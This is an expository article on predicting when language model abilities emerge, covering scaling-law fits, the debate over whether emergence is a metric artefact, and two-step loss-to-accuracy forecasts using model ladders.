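# Predicting when language model abilities emerge from smaller or less-trained models

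## What is an emergence point, and what counts as predicting one?

Most language model abilities improve gradually as developers build larger models. For some abilities, though, small models do no better than guessing, models ten times larger do no better either, and then a still larger model performs the task well. Researchers call these abilities emergent. The emergence point is the scale at which models first score clearly above guessing. Predicting it means estimating that scale from models that are smaller, or have had less training, than the first model to succeed.

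Several groups can use such predictions. Developers cannot tune a very large training run by trial and error, so they need small runs to stand in for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds that a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. A safety team that learns of an ability only from the finished model has to design its tests and safeguards afterwards. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also mentions investors and policymakers, who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as writing malicious software. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described the problem all these groups face, which is that a large model's overall error is predictable but its specific capabilities are not.

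### Tokens, loss and compute

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to make the correct token more probable. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%.

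Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training algorithm corrects the model. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

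Forecasters can get weaker models by training a model ladder, a series of models of increasing scale built with the same recipe. They can also use checkpoints, the less-trained copies of a model that developers save partway through training.

The tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, which is used throughout this literature, has four-option questions on 57 subjects, so its chance level is 25%. On a benchmark with open answers, such as arithmetic, chance level is about zero. Testers usually use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task. A model can fail a test when prompted but pass it after fine-tuning, so an emergence point depends on how the test is given.

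### Extrapolating the loss

Loss is the part of the problem that forecasters handle well. The simplest scaling law is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. After subtracting the floor and taking logarithms, the forecaster has a straight line, log(L − c) = log a + b log C, and can fit it to small models and extend it. The exponent is usually small, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the practical consequence that large multiples of compute may buy only modest reductions in loss. The same book treats the law as a local empirical model, since different training regimes can have different slopes.

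A second form has separate terms for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. E is the floor. Text is not fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss. According to *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), fitting L(C) requires only the best loss reached at each level of compute, whereas fitting L(N, D) requires well-tuned runs across many combinations of model size and data.

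Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the second form. They obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these constants, the model above, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, has a parameter term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.356, which gives a loss of 2.53 nats. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data uses 100 times the compute and has a loss of 2.13. A forecaster who had only these two models and knew the floor could extrapolate from them. The loss above the floor fell from 0.713 to 0.314, a factor of 0.44 for each hundredfold increase in compute, so b is about −0.18. Another hundredfold increase should reduce the loss above the floor to 0.138 and the total loss to 1.955. The formula gives the same loss for 100 billion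 parameters and 2 trillion tokens.

The original constants show how such an extrapolation can go wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimizer in the 2022 fit had stopped too early. For the smallest of the three models, the old and corrected constants give losses within 0.001 nats of each other. For the largest, which has 10,000 times the compute, the old constants give a loss of 1.897 nats instead of 1.955. The curve is so flat there that, on the corrected fit, lowering the loss by this 0.06 nats takes about 21 times the compute. A forecaster who expects an ability to appear at a loss of 1.897, and who uses the old constants to calculate the compute required, would get about a twentieth of the amount needed.

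Forecasts also become less accurate as they extrapolate further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to smaller runs, tested it on larger ones, and found that its errors grew as the compute gap widened. But a careful forecast can still be accurate across a large gap. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of an open series of models, describes a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10^23-FLOP run, based on models that used 300 times less compute.

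### Abilities that stay flat and then rise

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its test scores, because scores do not always follow loss in a simple way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which they do not, and defines an ability as emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance level up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part of the line would not predict the climb. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys rival definitions, including one that requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the network, and finds that Wei and colleagues' definition is the most used in academic work. It is also the one that suits forecasting, because anyone can check it against a score.

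In one of their curves, for arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rise in the same way at about 10^23 FLOPs. On MMLU, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are all at chance level at around 10^22 FLOPs and far above it at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

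Such curves look abrupt partly because they are plotted from few models. The model sizes and training compute that Wei and colleagues list show how wide the gaps between models are. In Word in Context, the last task in the table, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Model family | Last model before the rise | First model after it | Ratio of compute |
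|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7B parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs | 13B, 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29B, 2.3 × 10^22 | 69B, 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1B, 1.3 × 10^22 | 280B, 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1B, 8.5 × 10^21 | 70B, 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM (Google) | 62B, 2.9 × 10^23 | 540B, 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 |

Chinchilla's emergence point on MMLU could lie anywhere within a 66-fold range of compute. Any prediction within that range would count as correct but would be of little use to a developer. It is therefore better to test forecasts on closely spaced checkpoints, where the true emergence point is known more exactly. Researchers dispute whether the rise in score reflects a sudden change in the model or only the way testers score its answers, but a forecaster who cares about the score has to predict the rise in either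 case.

### The horizontal axis

An emergence point is a position on an axis, and researchers use at least three axes: parameters, compute and loss. The choice of axis can greatly change how far apart two models appear. Gopher passes the threshold on MMLU at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion, a fourfold difference, but their training compute is almost identical because Chinchilla was trained on more data.

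Training compute alone does not determine whether a model has an ability either. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model both used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, yet only the GPT-3 model could do the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beats chance while GPT-3's largest model, with slightly more compute and nearly three times the parameters, does not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. An emergence point measured in FLOPs therefore applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe can change it.

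Loss accounts for some of these differences because it reflects the result of training as well as the resources used. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.01 nats for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and 2.02 nats for one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that ability follows loss among models that share data, tokenization and architecture. If that holds for these two models, they should pass a threshold together despite a 22-fold difference in size. However, losses are not comparable between models that use different text or tokenization. Developers also need a scaling law to convert a forecast in nats into a compute budget, which brings in the risk of error described above.

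### Three forecasting tasks

People use the phrase "predicting emergence" for three tasks of very different difficulty.

**Forecasting a score after improvement has begun** means extending an existing trend, because some of the available models already beat chance. Snell and colleagues think highly accurate predictions are possible in this case. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score is an example, since it covered only problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve.

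**Forecasting the emergence point from pre-emergence models only.** Every available model is at or near chance level. Snell and colleagues call this emergence prediction, and they describe the curve with a hinge:

score = base + slope × max(L* − L, 0).

Here L is a model's pretraining loss and L* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Whenever L is above L*, the second term is zero, so the score equals the base regardless of the slope or the exact value of L*. Suppose that four models with losses of 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3 nats all score 25% on a four-option test. Those scores fit L* = 2.2 and L* = 2.0 equally well. On the scaling law worked out above, reaching a loss of 2.2 would take about 4 times the compute of the best model so far, and reaching 2.0 would take about 230 times. More flat scores from models this weak would not help to choose between the two values. The forecaster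 needs some other measurement on which the weak models already differ. Even with such a measurement, emergence has so far been predicted only a short distance ahead. In their best cases, Snell and colleagues predicted it up to 4 times ahead in compute, compared with 300 times for Marin's loss forecast.

A forecast can address whether an ability will emerge at all. If L* in the hinge formula lies below the floor of the scaling law, no amount of scaling by that recipe will reach it. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which no model of 2022 beat chance, among them multi-step arithmetic and finding checkmate in one move, and warned that some abilities may never emerge. But flat scores are poor evidence that an ability never will. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed Word in Context even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was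 at fault. PaLM later beat chance on that task with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without a design change to address either.

The opposite error is a false alarm, a forecast that an ability will emerge when it does not. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires cases in which the ability stays absent, but published collections of emergent abilities exclude those cases by construction. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) created them deliberately by training small models that could not acquire the ability, some because their training text did not require it and others because they had too few layers. This is not possible for frontier models, because a single training run costs too much to spend on a planned failure. If a score is still flat when the compute runs out, the ability may be out of reach, or it may need a larger run.

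### What a forecast must state

A forecast has to specify six things in advance so that anyone can judge whether it was right. A hypothetical forecast might read, "The model that our current recipe produces at 10^24 FLOPs will score between 35% and 50% on MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt. Our largest model so far used 10^22 FLOPs. We are 90% confident in this forecast and published it on 1 March, before the run began."

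The *task* includes both the questions and how they are asked, since fine-tuning or a different prompt can move the emergence point. The *metric* needs a fixed threshold if the forecast concerns emergence. Howe at first defined the event as a run reaching half of its own maximum score, but switched to an absolute threshold because a single outlier late in a run was enough to make that definition fail. The *target model* must be specified by its training recipe as well as its size, as PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model illustrates.

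The *extrapolation factor*, the target's compute divided by that of the largest model used to make the forecast, is 100 in the example. Readers need it to tell whether a forecast predicted an ability far in advance or only extended a visible trend slightly. Forecasts within a single training run need a similar figure, the warning time, which is the number of training steps between the forecast and the ability's emergence. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. Rules based on training loss and on an internal circuit that forms early ranked the runs equally well, each with a correlation of 0.977. The circuit rule gave a median warning of 975 training steps, while the loss rule gave 50, when the ability had already begun to appear.

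The *interval* gives how far off the forecast may be, and it is easy to get wrong. The 2022 Chinchilla fit put one exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. Intervals are reliable if, over many forecasts, the results fall inside them about as often as stated, so one success is little evidence of reliability.

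The *date of registration* shows that the forecaster did not know the outcome when making the forecast. Snell and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, but left those results out of the fit. This is a fair test of a method, but a researcher who can see the outcome may still unintentionally choose a formula or cut-off that matches it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) guards against this by publishing its fitted formulas with their coefficients, so that others could check them against models released later.

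## Why can test scores stay flat while a model improves?

A test score keeps only part of the information in a model's answers. Exact match, a common scoring rule for open answers, gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, and multiple-choice accuracy does so only if the model rates the right option above all the others. Under either rule, a model can move steadily closer to the right answer without earning a point, so a forecaster who looks only at the score will miss the progress.

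### All ten tokens right

Suppose every answer on a test is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. Its expected score under exact match is p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from about 0.1% to 35%, and nearly all of that increase comes after p passes 0.7.

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
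|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% | under 0.1% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the exact-match score rises by less than 3 percentage points over the first two steps and by 32 over the last two.

A test can also be too small to detect improvement. A tester with 100 questions would probably record zero for each of the first two models and conclude that neither can do the task. With 10,000 questions, the tester could expect about 10 correct answers from the first model and 60 from the second, which is enough to tell them apart. PassUntil, a method that samples answers to a problem until one is correct, can detect similarly small differences without more questions.

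### The case that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many published jumps arise in this way. In their model, the loss per token within a model family falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. With a positive exponent a and a constant c, the loss is (c/N)^a, the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(c/N)^a), and the exact-match score on an answer of k tokens is

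score = exp(−k(c/N)^a).

Although this formula contains no threshold, if k is large and N is plotted on the usual logarithmic axis, the score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The formula also implies that longer answers emerge later, because a model needs k^(1/a) times as many parameters to score as well on k-token answers as on one-token answers. If a were 0.5, ten-token answers would need 100 times the parameters. A tester can therefore move an emergence point a long way by changing only the length of the answers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a general proof that a score that switches from 0 to 1 when some quantity passes a fixed value will jump, however small the steps in which that quantity rises.

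Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Because only the scoring changed, this is good evidence that the metric caused the jump in these two tasks.

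Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They analysed published results because outsiders could not access most of the models with claimed emergent abilities. Of 39 metrics, only 4 showed any jumps that human annotators had labelled as emergent, and more than 92% of those jumps appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This evidence is weaker, because if testers use those two metrics for most tasks, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. As a more direct check, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA models jumped in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is a continuous metric that adds up, over all the options, the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

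"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes jumps produced on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks trained to compress and rebuild images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the images rebuilt to within a fixed error made the same networks appear to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models have that cause. The paper claims only that some reported abilities are products of the analysis, and it allows that others may be real.

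### Replies to the metric explanation

One reply accepts the mathematics but holds that emergence still matters. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), points out that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the outcome of interest may be inherently all-or-nothing. For example, a safety team that wants to know when a model will write working malicious software gets limited help from knowing that the model's failed attempts are improving smoothly.

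In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model's improvement to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Long reasoning succeeds only if many steps in a row succeed, so its success rate behaves like the ten-token score. Barak adds that forecasting faces a bigger problem, because for many real tasks nobody knows the steps in advance, so there is no per-step accuracy to measure. Even a precise forecast of a model's loss may therefore leave open which new tasks it will solve.

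Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already examined this in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs scored near chance while their loss on the correct answers kept improving, which fits the metric explanation. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every metric BIG-bench offered, including several that give partial credit. Part of that evidence is doubtful because two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can change abruptly themselves. Both count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply after a small rise in the error per token. A perfect three-word answer can even score zero on BLEU because it contains no four-word sequence to match. Transcribing English into phonetic symbols is a firmer case,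 since Wei notes a large kink in the loss itself.

The clearest counterexamples come from multiple-choice tests. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with a metric based on the model's log-probabilities, and both still showed emergence. Du and colleagues found the same on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. Across the checkpoints of three models, the probability of the right answer stayed at the guessing level until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. Long answers can't explain the flat scores on MMLU, because each answer is a single letter.

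Du and colleagues also saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, and they explain why this need not be progress on the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter a 25% probability scores 0.75. The lower score is better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. A fall from 1.5 towards the guessing level of 0.75 may therefore mean only that the model has become less overconfident.

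They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If the published scores are divided by the number of options, guessing on the four tasks would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model scores higher. In that case, most points on the smooth curves that seemed to remove the jumps come from models that were still guessing, and a jump remains between those models and the largest one.

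The metric explanation accounts well for flat scores when long answers are graded by exact match, but less well for those on multiple-choice tests. Recent surveys describe it as incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. Berti and colleagues describe another kind of discontinuity, in which training runs that differ only in their random seed produce results that fall into two separate groups.

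### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated where predictability is lost between a model's raw probabilities and its accuracy. They collected five families of open models' scores on individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and family, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute at every stage of the scoring. The results on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, were as follows:

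| Measure | How it is calculated | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | Taken from the model, out of everything it could have written | About 90% |
| Probability of the right option | Exponential of the log-probability | The same, for rank correlations |
| Share of the right option | Its probability divided by the total for all the listed options | About 40% |
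| Brier score | Squared errors of the shares, added up | Little or no change |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower again |

Taking the exponential keeps models in the same order, so a rank correlation does not change. The correlation falls sharply at the third measure, which is the first to include the probabilities of the wrong options. It falls further with accuracy, which reduces each set of shares to a 0 or a 1. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns, and the order of the measures held in at least 82% of the tested combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic.

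A model's score can fall even as it gives the right option more probability, because a wrong option can gain more. Suppose a weak model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. The right option has the largest share of the total, 0.02/0.05 or 40%, so the model answers correctly. A stronger model gives the right option 0.10, but it gives one wrong option 0.15 and the other two 0.01 each. The right option's share is now 0.10/0.27, or 37%, and the model answers incorrectly. The probability of the right option has risen fivefold, but the Brier score has worsened from 0.48 to 0.71 and accuracy on this question has fallen from 1 to 0, so correctly predicting the fivefold rise would not have been enough to predict either score.

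Test scores can plausibly stay flat while a model improves, because models learn what a reasonable answer looks like before they learn which answer is right. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss fell on right and wrong options alike, and accuracy rose substantially at the scale where the two losses separated. A forecaster therefore has to predict when the right option will become more probable than the wrong ones, and a curve for the right option alone does not show this.

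Such effects need not cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy depends on whether the right option is more probable than the strongest wrong one. A shift in probability between wrong options can change the model's answer if it favors one that was close behind the right option, but not if both remain very unlikely. The average probability of wrong options over a whole benchmark is therefore of little help in predicting the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. They leave open whether this would work, since at any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

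### From a smooth measure back to the score

Forecasters can still use smooth measures, usually task loss, which is the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates it as the negative log-probability of the correct option's text divided by that text's length in bytes. Task loss often changes while the score is flat, so forecasters can extrapolate from weak models. But it ignores the wrong options, which is partly why it is easier to predict. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related trade-off, in which a version of the Brier score that ignores how the options compare follows accuracy less closely on arithmetic and on questions in Persian.

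A forecast of task loss must still be converted into a forecast of the score. In 2023 Wei thought a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score that matters, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could do so for exact match or multiple choice. Models whose scores are still flat are a poor basis for the conversion, because those scores fit many emergence points equally well. The forecaster must use a much larger test to measure very small scores, estimate the conversion from models that have already improved, or assume a formula.

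The formula p^k is one candidate for converting per-token accuracy into an exact-match score, but it assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) acknowledge is false. If a model gets every token right on half of its ten-token answers and every token wrong on the other half, its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 50%, but the formula gives a score of 0.1%. Even if the formula holds, it magnifies forecasting errors. On a 100-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 99% gives a score of 37%, and 98% gives 13%, so a forecast that misses per-token accuracy by one percentage point can misjudge the score almost threefold.

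## Can an ability be forecast from training loss?

Many forecasters extrapolate a loss, then convert it into a test score. Their best forecasts have come within a percentage point of the true score for models with about 200 times the compute of the largest model they used. But the conversion requires small models that already beat chance, so the method mainly forecasts further improvement on tests where scores have already begun to rise.

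### The two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they first fit the Chinchilla formula, L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, to task loss in bits per byte instead of pretraining loss. They then convert this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that Meta had also used in its forecast for Llama 3:

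accuracy(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L0))).

L0 is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k controls how steep the curve is. In the published fits a is negative, so accuracy rises from about b + a at high loss towards b at low loss. To make a forecast, one uses the first formula to predict the target model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, then the second to predict accuracy from that loss.

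For Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, the published constants are

L = 1200.94/N^0.45 + 7897.19/D^0.48 + 0.95,

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.60/(1 + e^(−7.16(L − 0.89))).

One target model had 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. Its parameter term is 0.045 and its data term is 0.007, which gives a predicted loss of 1.002. The second formula converts this loss to a predicted accuracy of 58.6%. The study's own forecast, which used unrounded constants, was 58.7%, and the model scored 59.9%.

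This result was partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled. The first formula overestimated the loss by 4.3%, which lowered the forecast. Given the model's true loss, the second formula would have predicted about 63%, which is too high. The constants also imply that no model built with this recipe should score above about 64%, however large it is, because the loss cannot fall below 0.95.

Small changes in the constants can change the forecast a lot. The same calculation for MMLU gives 51.5%, but the study forecast 48.4%. Rounding the published constants to two decimal places is enough to explain the difference.

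### How well a model ladder predicts individual tasks

Bhagia and colleagues built a ladder of 16 small models. It had four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), each trained at four lengths (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). The targets were two larger models in the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. All the models had the same architecture and mix of training data.

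The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, 1.3% of the larger target's and less than 1% of the two combined. The smaller target used about 83 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

The researchers fit task loss using the final results of the 16 models. They fit the sigmoid using checkpoints as well, which gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They also added one artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible where the small models had no data.

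| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual | Errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.6, 0.3 |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.2, 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 1.2, 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.1, 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% | 5.2, 3.7 |
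| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% | 8.0, 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% | 10.4, 11.1 |

On the first four tasks the errors were about 2 points or less. On the other four they averaged 6.9 points, and were worst on the two sets of ARC science questions, where the two formulas' errors added up. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the first formula overestimated the loss by 7.0%, and the second would have underestimated accuracy by 7.6% even with the true loss. The ladder models had reached only the early part of the accuracy curve, so its later slope was hard to estimate from them.

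Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking in advance how much a task's loss and score fluctuate over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, fluctuation in the loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the sigmoid step. Much of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which they had left out of their main forecasts because its scores did not rise steadily with scale. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from their published figures is only about 0.33, so the check is less informative than it first appears.

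When the researchers cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7B target's, the relative error of the MMLU forecast rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training small ones for longer.

Small models also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying training settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per size. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. A poorly tuned ladder model has a higher loss than it could reach at its size, which distorts the first step of the forecast.

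### Forecasting an average

Average scores are easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks from a model's loss on C4, a collection of web text:

error(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL).

The forecaster fits ε, k and γ. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the answer's length in tokens, the equation becomes Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match.

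Six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were enough to predict the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 24 times as much compute as the largest of the six. For models trained on the RedPajama dataset, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual value. For two other datasets, it was off by 0.14% and 2.94%.

The same method did much worse on single tasks. On HellaSwag, its predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of the actual value, depending on the training data. Overestimates on some tasks can offset underestimates on others, so an accurate average is weak evidence that the prediction for any one task is accurate. It also gives little indication of when a particular ability will emerge.

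Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. Even on these tasks, they needed fairly large models to fit the conversion. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the extrapolation factor from 24 to about 280 and the error on the RedPajama forecast from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### Going directly from compute to accuracy

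Errors in the first step of a two-step forecast carry over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore leave out the loss and fit accuracy directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On a four-option test, for example, 40% accuracy gives a Q of 0.2. The formula has only two constants, but it produces an S-shaped curve. If −log Q is 4.6 for a small model, Q is 0.01. As compute grows, successive halvings of −log Q raise Q to 0.10, then 0.32, then 0.56.

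The researchers fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for two-step forecasts using a sigmoid and 6.7% for those using a straight line. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because in a separate breakdown over twelve benchmarks the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, and its error on the coding test LBPP was 13.4%.

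Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a direct forecast, with less success. They merged their two formulas into one, and its errors for the 7B model were larger than those of the two-step method on four of the eight tasks. But they had to estimate the merged formula's seven constants from 16 final results, because it could not use the checkpoints, whereas Krajewski and colleagues had two constants and far more training runs. The direct approach extrapolated better in the closer comparison, but only over a short distance and with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. These studies do not show that its advantage lasts at the extrapolation factors of 83 and 200 that the model ladder covered.

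The direct formula also has trouble with flat scores, because Q is zero at chance level and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain level of compute, which differed from task to task.

### Does the same loss mean the same ability?

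Two-step forecasts assume that models with the same loss will have about the same score, whatever their size. Du and colleagues tested this with pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints from about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted score against loss, the three models' points fell on the same curve.

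On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The shared threshold is surprising because the tests differ so much in language and format. Du and colleagues suggest that these four are harder than the rest.

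If the threshold η is known, a scaling law can convert it into a model size. With the amount of training data held fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an arbitrarily large model would reach on that data. The ability then emerges at

N = N0(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

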